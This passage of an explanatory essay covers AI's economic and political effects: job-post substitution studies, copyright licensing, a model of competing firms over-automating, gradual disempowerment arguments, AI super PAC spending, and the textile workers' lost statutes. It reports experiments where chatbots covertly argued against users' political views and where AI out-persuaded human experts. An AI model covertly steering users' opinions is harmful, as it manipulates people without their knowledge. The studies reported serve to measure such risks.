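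Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied more than a million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large freelancing platform. They found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work fell 21 percent relative to posts for work that AI was less able to do. Image generators reduced posts for image creation by 17 percent. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam found that when an online image marketplace began to accept AI images, buyers gained from the wider choice, but AI images crowded out those made without AI.

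These market studies show substitution quite convincingly, but not how much of it depended on illegal copying. A client who now generates a logo instead of paying $200 for one cares whether the logo is good enough, not where the training images came from.

### If creators won every case

Suppose the courts gave creators everything they wanted, requiring AI companies to get a licence for every protected work they train on and counting dilution fully against them. Would novelists and translators keep their incomes?

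AI companies could still train on other material. In 2025 a group led by the nonprofit EleutherAI released eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two small models on it. The models performed about as well as early Llama models of the same size trained with a similar amount of computation. They were years behind the best systems, so a strict licensing rule would probably make some models worse for a time. Companies could fill part of the gap with synthetic data produced by other AI models. Bruni reports the concern that heavy use of synthetic data would make models less reliable.

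Companies could also buy licences, and they would not need everyone's consent. If the novelist refuses but a thousand other romance writers accept, a model can learn the genre from their work and still compete with her. Some creators have already agreed to AI training without expecting it. Adobe trained its Firefly image generator largely on its own stock library, relying on terms that the contributing photographers and illustrators had accepted before Firefly existed.

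Licence fees might not make AI much more expensive to use, either. A fixed fee for training does not rise with each page the model generates, so a company can spread it over a very large number of customers. In the translator's case, an AI service did $60,000 worth of work for $1,000. If licensing tripled the price, the clients would still save $57,000.

How much creators would receive depends on the licence price, and prices so far vary widely. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence to an AI company. A novelist with ten books would get $25,000, or about $8,300 a year, which would replace roughly two fifths of the $20,000 she loses annually in the example. Several such deals might replace all of it. Meta considered spending up to $100 million on licences. That comes to about $200 a book if spread over as many books as the Anthropic settlement covered,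 or $2,000 for her ten books. If every author had to license, the price would probably be closer to $200 a book, because any one author's books add little to a model.

Royalties on output have a different weakness because they may replace little of the income a creator loses. Suppose the novelist earns $3 on each copy she sells, while AI romances sell for $1, of which 10 cents goes to the authors whose books trained the model. Each sale she loses to an AI romance costs her $3 and brings in 10 cents, which she shares with the other authors.

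The translator might get nothing, because commercial translators often assign the copyright in their work to the client. Newspapers likewise own what their staff reporters write. The client or newspaper would receive any licence fee for that material, even after dismissing the people who wrote it. Authors Alliance expects licensing mainly to enrich large owners and to do little for average or future authors. But according to the evidence in *Kadrey*, when Meta approached book publishers, it learned that they generally didn't hold the right to license books for AI training, because the authors had kept it. Publishers may well ask for that right in new contracts, and a first-time novelist would find it hard to refuse.

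### What a licence could still be worth

A licensing rule can still help creators. The plaintiffs in the OpenAI litigation claim rights in 10.8 million works. If each work qualified separately for the minimum award of $750, the total would be $8.1 billion. A company facing that bill has good reason to negotiate, as Anthropic did, and to accept terms that go beyond money. When Universal Music settled its case against Udio, an AI music generator, in October 2025, Udio stopped letting users download the songs they had made and agreed to build a licensed service with Universal. The settlement gave Universal some control over how a competing product reached the market, which a freelance translator could not have gained by objecting to a cheaper competitor.

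That control depends on creators acting together. In a case that music publishers brought over song lyrics, Anthropic told the court that training a general-purpose model required essentially all the text publicly available online, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). Anthropic also said that it had no particular need for the publishers' lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). Both claims can be true, because a company may need the work of most writers without needing that of any particular one.

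Universal could bargain because it controls a large share of recorded music. Book authors hold their rights individually, and Meta found no organization that could license them collectively. If authors formed one, they might obtain much better terms than the novelist could alone, though antitrust law might keep them from bargaining together, as it does other freelancers. Legislatures could avoid this problem by imposing levies that pay creators as a group. Licensing would favor the richest AI companies, which can afford the fees and already own a lot of data. Creators might then have only two or three buyers to negotiate with.

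## Why might competing firms automate more than is good for any of them?

In Posner's example of the two gas stations, the old station's lost sales are a pecuniary externality, which leaves society no poorer. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a market where this reasoning fails. Workers are also customers, and people who lose their jobs to AI buy less. A firm that replaces its workers keeps everything it saves on wages, but other firms bear most of the resulting loss in sales. If every firm does this, they can all earn lower profits than if none had.

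*Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* (Ganz, 2026) links this to Karl Marx's idea of coercive competition, in which rivalry pushes each firm into choices that make sense for it but damage the economy they all depend on. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add a way to calculate how far the firms will take automation and what would stop them.

### A tenth of the damage

Imagine ten firms that make everyday goods. Each has the same number of jobs, and either a worker or an AI system can do each job. If a year's wage is 1, four numbers describe the market (the values are illustrative, not estimates):

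- *N* is the number of firms, here 10.
- *s* is what a firm saves by automating a job. If AI costs 0.4 a year, *s* is 0.6.
- *ℓ* is the spending that the ten firms together lose for each displaced worker. Suppose workers spend half their income on these goods, and a displaced worker finds other work that pays only a fifth as much. Their income falls by 0.8 and their spending on the goods by 0.4, so *ℓ* is 0.4.
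- *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder. The easiest job costs nothing extra to hand over to AI, but once a firm has automated a share *α* of its jobs, the next one costs an extra *kα*. Here *k* is 1.

The firms sell identical goods at the same price, so each receives a tenth of what customers spend. A firm that displaces a worker therefore loses only *ℓ*/*N*, or 0.04, in sales, while the other nine lose a combined 0.36.

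A firm will keep automating until the next job would cost as much as it saves, which happens when *s* = *ℓ*/*N* + *kα*. Each firm therefore automates this share of its jobs:

(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k* = (0.6 − 0.04) / 1 = 56 percent

Someone who owned all ten firms would count the whole of the lost spending and automate much less:

(*s* − *ℓ*) / *k* = (0.6 − 0.4) / 1 = 20 percent

If all the firms automate a share *α*, each one's profit per job changes by *sα* − *ℓα* − *kα*²/2. At 20 percent, profit rises by 0.02. At 56 percent, each firm saves 0.336 but loses 0.224 in sales and spends 0.157 on the transition, so its profit is 0.045 lower than if no firm had automated. Workers' combined income falls by 45 percent, compared with 16 percent when firms automate 20 percent.

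The owners may understand all this and still automate too much. The table shows how one firm's profit per job changes depending on what it and its nine rivals do.

| | Rivals automate 20% | Rivals automate 56% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm automates 20% | +0.020 | –0.110 |
| The firm automates 56% | +0.085 | –0.045 |

The firm earns more by automating 56 percent whatever its rivals do. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that holds back still loses sales because its rivals' automation has made customers poorer, and it gives up savings that would have offset part of the loss.

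More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would automate 20 percent of jobs, two firms would each automate 40 percent, and a hundred firms would each automate almost 60 percent. More productive AI also makes the problem worse. If an AI system produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm has a further reason to automate, which is to gain market share, even though no firm's share grows when they all do it.

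No firm in the model violates anyone's rights. Each can automate and still give its workers the notice and severance the law requires, sell its goods honestly and keep its contracts. The other nine firms have no claim to the money that a rival's former employees used to spend. The model does give a reason to doubt the public benefit that, on Cornell's theory, permits firms to harm their rivals.

### Which policies change the decision?

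Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare several remedies by whether each closes the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them jointly. Applying their formulas to the ten firms gives these results.

| Policy | Jobs each firm automates | Jointly most profitable share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56% | 20% |
| Basic income paid from general revenue | 56% | 20% |
| 30 percent tax on profits | 56% | 20% |
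| Workers receive half of all profits | 55% | 20% |
| Retraining, so that displaced workers recover 60 percent of their pay | 58% | 40% |
| Five of the ten firms agree to hold back | 40% (members), 56% (others) | 20% |
| Automation tax of 0.36 per job | 20% | 20% |

A universal basic income gives everyone the same payment whether or not they have lost a job. It raises a firm's sales by the same amount however much the firm automates, so automating the next job is just as profitable as before. It could even widen the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be good for them, because it could attract new firms to the market, leaving each firm with a smaller share of the lost spending. A tax on profits also leaves the incentive to automate unchanged, because the choice that maximizes a firm's profit is the same whether it keeps 70 percent of that profit or all of it.

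Giving workers a share of profits helps a little, because they spend part of it on the firms' goods. But even if workers received all the profits, the firms would still automate 53 percent of jobs. No firm would share its profits voluntarily, since each dollar it gave its workers would bring back only 5 cents in sales.

Retraining leads firms to automate slightly more, but displaced workers lose less income, so more automation is in the firms' joint interest. The gap between how much they automate and how much would be best for them jointly narrows from 36 percentage points to 18, and would close if displaced workers recovered all their pay. If those workers moved into better-paid jobs, competing firms would automate too little, because most of the extra spending would go to each firm's rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this has often happened eventually, but cite evidence that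 displaced workers have usually suffered large, lasting losses of earnings. Severance pay and wage insurance also help by replacing lost income. A union can bargain for severance, but only with its members' own employer, while nine tenths of the lost sales fall on other firms.

An agreement among the firms to limit automation would address the right problem, but it is hard to sustain. If five of the ten firms hold back, all ten do better than with no agreement, but the five outsiders gain the most. A member could also raise its profit by secretly automating more, since its rivals can't easily see how it organizes its work. Even if they found out, they could not undo the investment. Competition law might also prohibit such an agreement.

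An automation tax is a charge on each task moved from a person to a machine, set equal to the loss this imposes on others. Economists call a charge of this kind a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. Each firm already bears *ℓ*/*N* of the loss it causes, so the tax has to cover the rest:

*ℓ* − *ℓ*/*N* = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) = 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

With the tax, the firm stops automating when *s* − 0.36 − 0.04 = *kα*, so it automates the 20 percent that is best for the firms jointly. For a job that pays $60,000, the tax would be $21,600 a year.

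Whether the firms benefit from the tax depends on what the government does with the revenue. When all the firms automate less, each firm's profit rises by 0.065 per job, from a loss of 0.045 to a gain of 0.02, but each would pay 0.072 per job in tax. If the government kept the money, the firms would be slightly worse off than with no tax. They get the full benefit only if the government returns the money to them as a fixed sum that doesn't depend on how much they automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the revenue on displaced workers, particularly on retraining, which would shrink the problem and allow a lower tax later.

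### When firms in different trades share customers

In the model, displaced workers used to buy their own industry's products. But translators don't buy many translations, so if a translation agency dismisses its staff, supermarkets, landlords and restaurants bear most of the lost sales and the agency bears almost none. The problem therefore extends beyond firms that compete with each other, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a single-industry model understates it.

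*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region where law offices, design studios and other service firms share the same local customers. Each firm already uses AI and can either keep a full team of specialists, who make the service more valuable, or cut the team and let AI do more of the work. Firms must pay salaries even when business is slow, while AI fees rise and fall with the number of client jobs.

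Suppose a firm with a full team pays $500,000 in salaries and keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after AI fees. An automated firm pays $200,000 in salaries and keeps 70 cents. If workers spend five sixths of their pay locally, the $300,000 cut in salaries reduces local spending by $250,000. When every firm keeps its team, each might sell $1.65 million of services and earn $985,000. A firm that automated alone would earn $955,000, so none does. When every firm has automated, average sales fall to $1.4 million and profits to $780,000. A firm that then rebuilt its team alone would earn $760,000, even before the cost of recruiting and training.

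Firms in this region can therefore get stuck in either situation, and their expectations may decide which. If they expect local demand to shrink, they cut their teams, which makes it shrink. Unlike the ten firms, they don't always gain by automating, so a temporary policy may be enough. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams. The payments need no public money and end once all the teams are back. California's electric vehicle rules already move money between firms in a similar way, since carmakers that sell too few electric vehicles can buy credits from those that sell more.

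Both models predict that firms can lose by automating together, but they differ on whether local ownership helps. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, excess automation shrinks when owners spend more of their profits on the industry's goods. Banerjee and Wang find that local ownership can make it easier for a region to get stuck with harmful automation, because automated firms still send a larger share of each sale to an AI supplier elsewhere.

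### Where does the missing money go?

Money that workers no longer receive goes to somebody else. The basic model in *The AI Layoff Trap* assumes that none of the money going to owners or AI suppliers returns to the industry as spending on its goods. This is the model's most questionable assumption. If owners spent the money on yachts, boatbuilders would earn more and buy more everyday goods. If owners saved it, interest rates should fall until other people borrowed and spent it, perhaps on new data centers. In either case, total spending would recover, and the loss would be a pecuniary externality after all.

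Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that this objection would be correct, and would remove the case for a corrective tax, if interest rates could adjust freely. They reply that rates sometimes can't fall far enough because they are already near zero, and that people who have lost their jobs often can't borrow, however low rates are. They also argue that rich owners buy few extra everyday goods, and that a maker of cheap clothing can't quickly switch to luxury products. These replies are reasonable but come from outside the model, which has no interest rates or saving. The tax is therefore justified only when such obstacles exist.

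Another objection is that falling prices naturally slow such a spiral, as the economist Brian Albrecht argues in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a criticism of an essay about a similar cycle of layoffs and falling demand. Prices do fall in *The AI Layoff Trap*. The ten firms always sell everything they can produce, so customers who spend 0.224 less per job still get the same goods. The paper counts the firms' lost revenue as a loss but not the buyers' savings as a gain.

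Including those savings changes the explanation for the damage, but the damage remains. At 56 percent automation, buyers gain 0.224 per job, while owners lose 0.045 and workers lose 0.448. Together they are poorer because the firms use AI that costs 0.4 to replace people whose next-best work is worth only 0.2. That is a failure of the labor market as much as a shortage of customers. If wages could fall freely, workers could keep their jobs by accepting about 0.4, the price of the AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas agree that this would stop the race to automate, but only by lowering wages almost to the cost of the AI.

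*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) uses a fuller model in which prices and wages adjust and households can save. In this model, automation lowers long-run consumption if it makes existing equipment obsolete, pushes people into less skilled work and mostly enriches a narrow group of owners. It raises consumption if productivity grows faster and more households own shares. A rough comparison with US data puts the US near the boundary between the two cases. But Bayraktar chose several of the most important numbers to illustrate scenarios and calls the pessimistic one a stress test, so the comparison is weak evidence about which case will occur.

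Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have not estimated their model from data either. They suggest looking for falling profits in industries that are laying off many workers, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. But they acknowledge that AI has not yet displaced enough workers for this test. Their model is a good reason to doubt that competition always benefits firms or society, but there is no evidence yet that the trap is operating.

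### When automating everything pays

Suppose AI improves until it costs 0.05 a year, and *k* falls to 0.1 because firms have learned how to use it. The ten firms now automate every job, and a single owner of all ten would do the same. An automation tax of 0.36 would not change anyone's decision. Profits rise by 0.5 per job and buyers save 0.4, while workers lose 0.8. Economists would call the change efficient because the winners could compensate the workers and still come out ahead.

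Nothing in the market makes them do so. In this case, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits. Neither policy corrects excessive automation, but that doesn't matter here because there is no excess to correct and the remaining task is to share the gains.

The payments could restore workers' spending, but not the bargaining power they had while employers needed them. Someone who lives on a basic income can't go on strike against the firms that fund it. The model measures profits, wages and spending. By those measures, a fully automated economy with generous payments would be a success even if recipients had no say in their size.

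## How could people who lose economic value also lose political influence?

People who live on a basic income can't strike to protect it, but they can vote for parties that promise to keep the payments up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this protection would weaken too. In its account, economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials and audiences. If AI took over these roles, institutions could gradually stop doing what people want, even without a rogue AI or a sudden leap in the technology.

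### What people supply

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, protest or boycott a company. They also have influence because institutions need their work. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever run without human work.

| What people supply | How this gives them influence | What could replace it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Employers have to attract workers and avoid strikes | AI systems and robots |
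| Spending | Firms make what people will pay for | Purchases by other firms, including firms run by AI |
| Taxes | Governments collect more when people are healthy, educated and willing to pay | Taxes on AI profits |
| Military and police service | Soldiers and police can refuse orders | Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance |
| Public administration | Officials use their own judgment and can object | AI systems that draft, interpret and apply rules |
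| Culture | Ideas survive only if people pass them on | AI systems that create and spread content |

Suppose the translator pays $15,000 a year in tax and uses $10,000 worth of public services. The government gains $5,000 a year, and would gain more if better schools or hospitals helped the translator earn more. If the translator loses all work and receives a basic income of $30,000, the government loses $40,000 a year. It no longer has a financial reason to invest in the translator's skills, and it would save money if the translator emigrated.

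Even dictators need soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on the population they come from. Automated weapons would not refuse unless someone designed them to. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a government predict unrest and stop it early, which would remove revolution as a last resort.

Many of these changes would look like improvements. AI officials might be faster, more consistent and harder to bribe than human ones, and crime might fall. The cultural part of the argument is the most speculative. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation. But people would still choose much of what they read and watch, and nobody has shown that harmful ideas last longer when AI spreads them.

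### How one loss speeds the next

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can worsen failures as easily as correct them. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. Similarly, a company that replaces its workers with AI has more money to lobby for rules that let it automate further, while the workers have less money to oppose them.

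Redistribution has a related problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but people then depend entirely for their economic security on a state that needs them less because it no longer relies on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Competition between countries adds pressure to replace human officials and soldiers, since a country that keeps them may fall behind one that doesn't.

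People could lose political influence in this way without anyone breaking a law or wanting it to happen, but this may be unlikely. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores the collapse of democratic institutions after AGI as a "tail risk", an improbable outcome with very severe consequences.

### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their revenue from something other than their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual examples are oil exporters. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predict that AGI would put other governments in the same position. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would get no financial return from spending on schools, and companies would get none from spending on training or salaries. Drago and Laine think the effect could be stronger than in oil states, because oil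 fields still need some workers and eventually run dry, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy.

Research on oil and democracy gives this prediction mixed support. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011 with data going back to 1800. They compared each country with its own past and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and kept the profits. If they are right, the harm comes from governments receiving the money directly, which is what Drago and Laine's argument requires.

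Existing institutions also affect whether people keep their political influence. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries with strong democracies did not. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

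Autocracies also differ widely in how well they serve their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a little over $8,000 per person in annual resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt provide public services to win support. If they are right, rulers would lose this reason to provide services if AI made revolt hopeless.

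If AGI arrived, rich democracies would have institutions more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's, which is encouraging. But oil provides only about 30 percent of Norway's public revenue, and the country still needs its workers, so it has never faced the situation that Drago and Laine describe.

The comparison with oil also assumes that AI companies make large profits. Oil is profitable because cheap oil fields are scarce. The AI service that replaced the translator only covered its costs, and the clients kept the savings. If competition keeps prices this low, a government could not fund itself by taxing a few AI companies. It would have to tax the many firms and households that benefit from cheap AI, and would still need their cooperation. The comparison works better if a few companies keep control of chips, energy or the best models.

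### What the money bought in 2026

In the United States, rich people and companies can lawfully turn money into political influence by giving to super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

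The industry got little for its money. The most it spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. By late October, the networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, which Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, links to public anger about data centers and jobs.

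Leading the Future helped defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, by spending more than $8.1 million against him in a Democratic primary. But Public First spent about $15 million to support him, and the winner also campaigned on AI safety. AI money was on both sides nationally as well. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million from groups that favor the industry and $44.4 million from groups that want more safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds.

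These results are evidence against the idea that AI money already controls elections. They are weaker evidence about what larger sums could do, since $79 million is about a twentieth of what Anthropic paid to settle with book authors. Companies can also lobby, which voters rarely notice. Lobbyists received a record of almost $130 million for AI-related federal work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026, their highest total yet. These figures don't show whether or how the lobbying changed any laws.

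Laine expects money to buy more after AGI than it does now. A rich donor today needs talented strategists, lawyers and organizers, who are hard to find and have convictions of their own. If AI could do their work, donors could buy competence directly, and talented people without money would lose one of their main routes to influence. Millidge's aristocrats could not buy competence this way. Rich donors could do so only if AI systems reliably served whoever paid for them.

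### Argument and advice

People without money can still try to persuade others, but AI is now better at this than human experts, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and human persuaders try to change strangers' minds about British policy questions. The strangers rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. AI moved their ratings 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000.

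In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

AI persuaded people more than human debaters did, mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. But among people the researchers surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

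In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use for whatever they liked, rather than asking them to agree to a long argument about politics. After four weeks, some people's chatbots began to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. In a different group, a single conversation that openly argued against the person's view moved it by 21 points.

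The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Four in ten people in its group never saw it mention the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. Users also found it slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to keep using it. Timing explains part of the difference between the open and covert effects, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old.

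The experiment is reassuring about secret instructions on a single issue. It did not test what happens when a company trains its model to be more persuasive or slants its answers across many subjects, though outsiders would find a broad slant easier to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents, if they can afford the best systems and the companies controlling those systems allow it.

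So far, few voters ask AI whom to vote for. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.5 percent were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation.

Officials may rely on AI much more. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. An official who takes better advice does nothing wrong, but the human advisers lose their role in the decision, much as the translator lost clients. Citizens would still elect the official but might have little influence over the advice.

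### Rights need a state

Like property, other claim-rights depend on state enforcement, and governments can weaken them without repealing them. In 2013 the British government introduced fees of up to £1,200 to bring a case in an employment tribunal. Workers kept the same rights against unfair dismissal, but claims fell by about two thirds. The trade union Unison challenged the fees, and the UK Supreme Court struck them down in 2017.

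British workers regained access to the tribunals because their union could pay for years of litigation and the government obeyed the court. A group without money, organization or leverage could lose its severance rights or basic income through ordinary legislation and might be unable to reverse the decision. This makes the original argument about lawful competition more serious, because people might lose influence despite their rights and then lose those rights too.

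AI could also make rights easier to use. A cheap AI lawyer would help a dismissed worker who can't afford a human one. But in *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI systems to write, interpret and enforce law as well as use it. The worker's AI lawyer might then argue before an AI judge under rules that AI wrote, and the worker would have to trust whoever oversees those systems.

### Voters the economy does not need

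Retired people are the best counterexample to this argument. Most of them cost the government money, yet they are among the most powerful groups in rich democracies. Social Security paid about $1.5 trillion in 2024 to some 68 million Americans, most of them retired, and Italy spends roughly 16 percent of its GDP on public pensions. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to cut their income. The translator who loses work also keeps an equal vote, and if AI displaced most people, they would be a majority of voters.

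Defenders of the disempowerment argument can reply that these arrangements arose while governments needed most of their citizens. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to receive them, and retired people earned theirs by working. Payroll taxes provide about nine tenths of Social Security's income, so the program would need a new source of money if wages collapsed.

People who have never been able to work are a closer comparison than pensioners. The average retired American worker receives about $2,070 a month in 2026. Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are old or disabled, including those who have never held a job, pays at most $994 a month in federal money and excludes most people with over $2,000 in savings. The difference suggests that much of pensioners' political strength comes from having worked, though it doesn't prove that voters neglect unproductive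 people, since retired workers paid contributions for decades. Still, Supplemental Security Income supports more than seven million people, few of whom could put economic pressure on anyone.

People don't have to be economically productive to vote, but their votes take effect only if other people cooperate. A president who loses an election and wants to stay in office needs officials to falsify the count or soldiers to ignore it, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems that obey the president did those jobs, voters would lose this protection even if every adult kept the right to vote. This seems to be the strongest part of the disempowerment argument, but it is also one of the easier parts to address, because legislatures could keep people in these posts or require AI systems in them to obey the courts.

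People can also regulate AI while they still have influence, and the 2026 ballot measures suggest that many want to. Kulveit and colleagues agree that it is not too late, and suggest human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. But they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because firms have more reason to evade rules that cost them more, and countries that adopt strict rules may fall behind those that don't.

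### Evidence that could settle it

The 2026 elections can't settle the dispute, since both sides expect people to win political fights while the economy still depends on them. A better test would be a democracy whose government starts to depend on AI profits for revenue. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. By their figures, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022, while oil provides about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

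Suppose AI profits supplied most of a democracy's revenue. If payments to people without jobs kept pace with national income, and voters could still pass rules that AI companies opposed, the optimists would probably be right. If the payments rose only with prices while the economy grew much faster, or popular rules kept failing to pass, Kulveit and colleagues would have a much stronger case. They also propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how complex legislation becomes and how much elections and other democratic mechanisms still influence government decisions.

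Clear evidence might come too late to be useful. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, by the time payments fall behind and popular laws fail, voters will already have lost much of the power they need to respond.

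## What happened to earlier groups displaced by lawful competition?

AI has displaced too few people so far to show whether those who lose their economic role also lose their influence. In older cases, enough time has passed to see the results. English textile workers, English commoners, and American telephone operators, musicians and dockworkers each faced a lawful change to something cheaper or more productive. The questions for each group are what right its members held, how the law treated that right, what happened to their income and influence, and whether later generations recovered.

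| Group | What they held | What happened to it | Could they still stop production? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English textile workers, 1802–1837 | Old statutes that limited machines and required apprenticeship | Parliament suspended and then repealed the statutes | Rarely |
| English commoners, 1750–1830 | Rights and customs of using common land | Commissioners gave land for recognised rights and ended the other uses | No |
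| US telephone operators, 1920–1940 | No claim to their jobs | – | Less with each dial exchange |
| US musicians, 1935–1948 | A disputed property right in recorded performances | A federal appeals court rejected it | Yes, for new records |
| US West Coast dockworkers, 1960 | Contract rules on loads and crew sizes | Employers paid the union to give them up | Yes |

Parliament enclosed the commons by statute, and the telephone operators' own employer replaced them, so neither the commoners nor the operators lost to a rival seller.

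### The weavers' statutes

English textile workers had stronger rights on paper than most workers have today. A law from the reign of Edward VI banned gig mills, machines that raised the surface of woollen cloth. The Statute of Artificers of 1563 required a seven-year apprenticeship for anyone entering an existing trade. By 1800 many employers ignored both laws. Even the trustees of the Leeds cloth halls accepted five years of training instead of seven, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history. Judges had also narrowed the apprenticeship rule by applying it only to trades that existed in 1563. Adam Smith noted in 1776 that this left out many of Manchester's trades.

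Around 1802, woollen workers began to prosecute employers under the old laws, and the employers asked Parliament for relief. One witness predicted that enforcing the apprenticeship rule would put nine tenths of the existing workers out of a job. In response, Parliament suspended the woollen statutes in 1803, renewed the suspension repeatedly, and repealed the statutes in the *Woollen Manufacture Act 1809*. Parliament also ended magistrates' power to fix wages in 1813 and the general apprenticeship rule in 1814.

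The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* of 1806 opened by expressing satisfaction that no decline in the woollen trade had prompted the inquiry. Manufacturers objected to the old laws for restricting free competition.

Cotton weavers who worked hand looms at home suffered the best-documented fall in pay. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put their average earnings in 1806 at 240 pence (£1) a week, twice what cotton factory workers earned. By 1820 they earned 99 pence, and by 1830 only 75, although consumer prices had risen slightly since the start of the century. A parliamentary committee calculated that a week's pay bought an average of 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat around 1800, but only 103 pounds around 1820. Weavers may have worked four days a week in their best years, but by the 1830s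 many worked six, for 14 to 16 hours a day.

The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame for the fall in hand-loom weavers' pay, spread too late to explain all of it. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 hand-loom weavers, 56,000 more than in 1806. Weaving was easy to learn, so people kept entering the trade while pay collapsed. An apprenticeship rule that covered cotton might have slowed their entry. The power loom better explains why pay did not recover after 1820. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could weave up to 15 times as much as a hand-loom weaver, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms.

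The weavers also asked for a legal minimum wage. Members of Parliament had listened sympathetically to a minimum-wage bill in 1795, and many small cotton manufacturers supported a similar proposal in 1808, but *The Industrial Revolution* says the tone changed markedly afterwards. In 1835 John Maxwell told the House of Commons that the matter involved "almost the existence of a million of people", according to *Hand-loom Weavers* in Hansard, the official record of debates. Hansard also records that in 1837 an opponent said he would like to see a weavers' bill introduced so that its supporter might be convinced it was impracticable, and Parliament never passed one.

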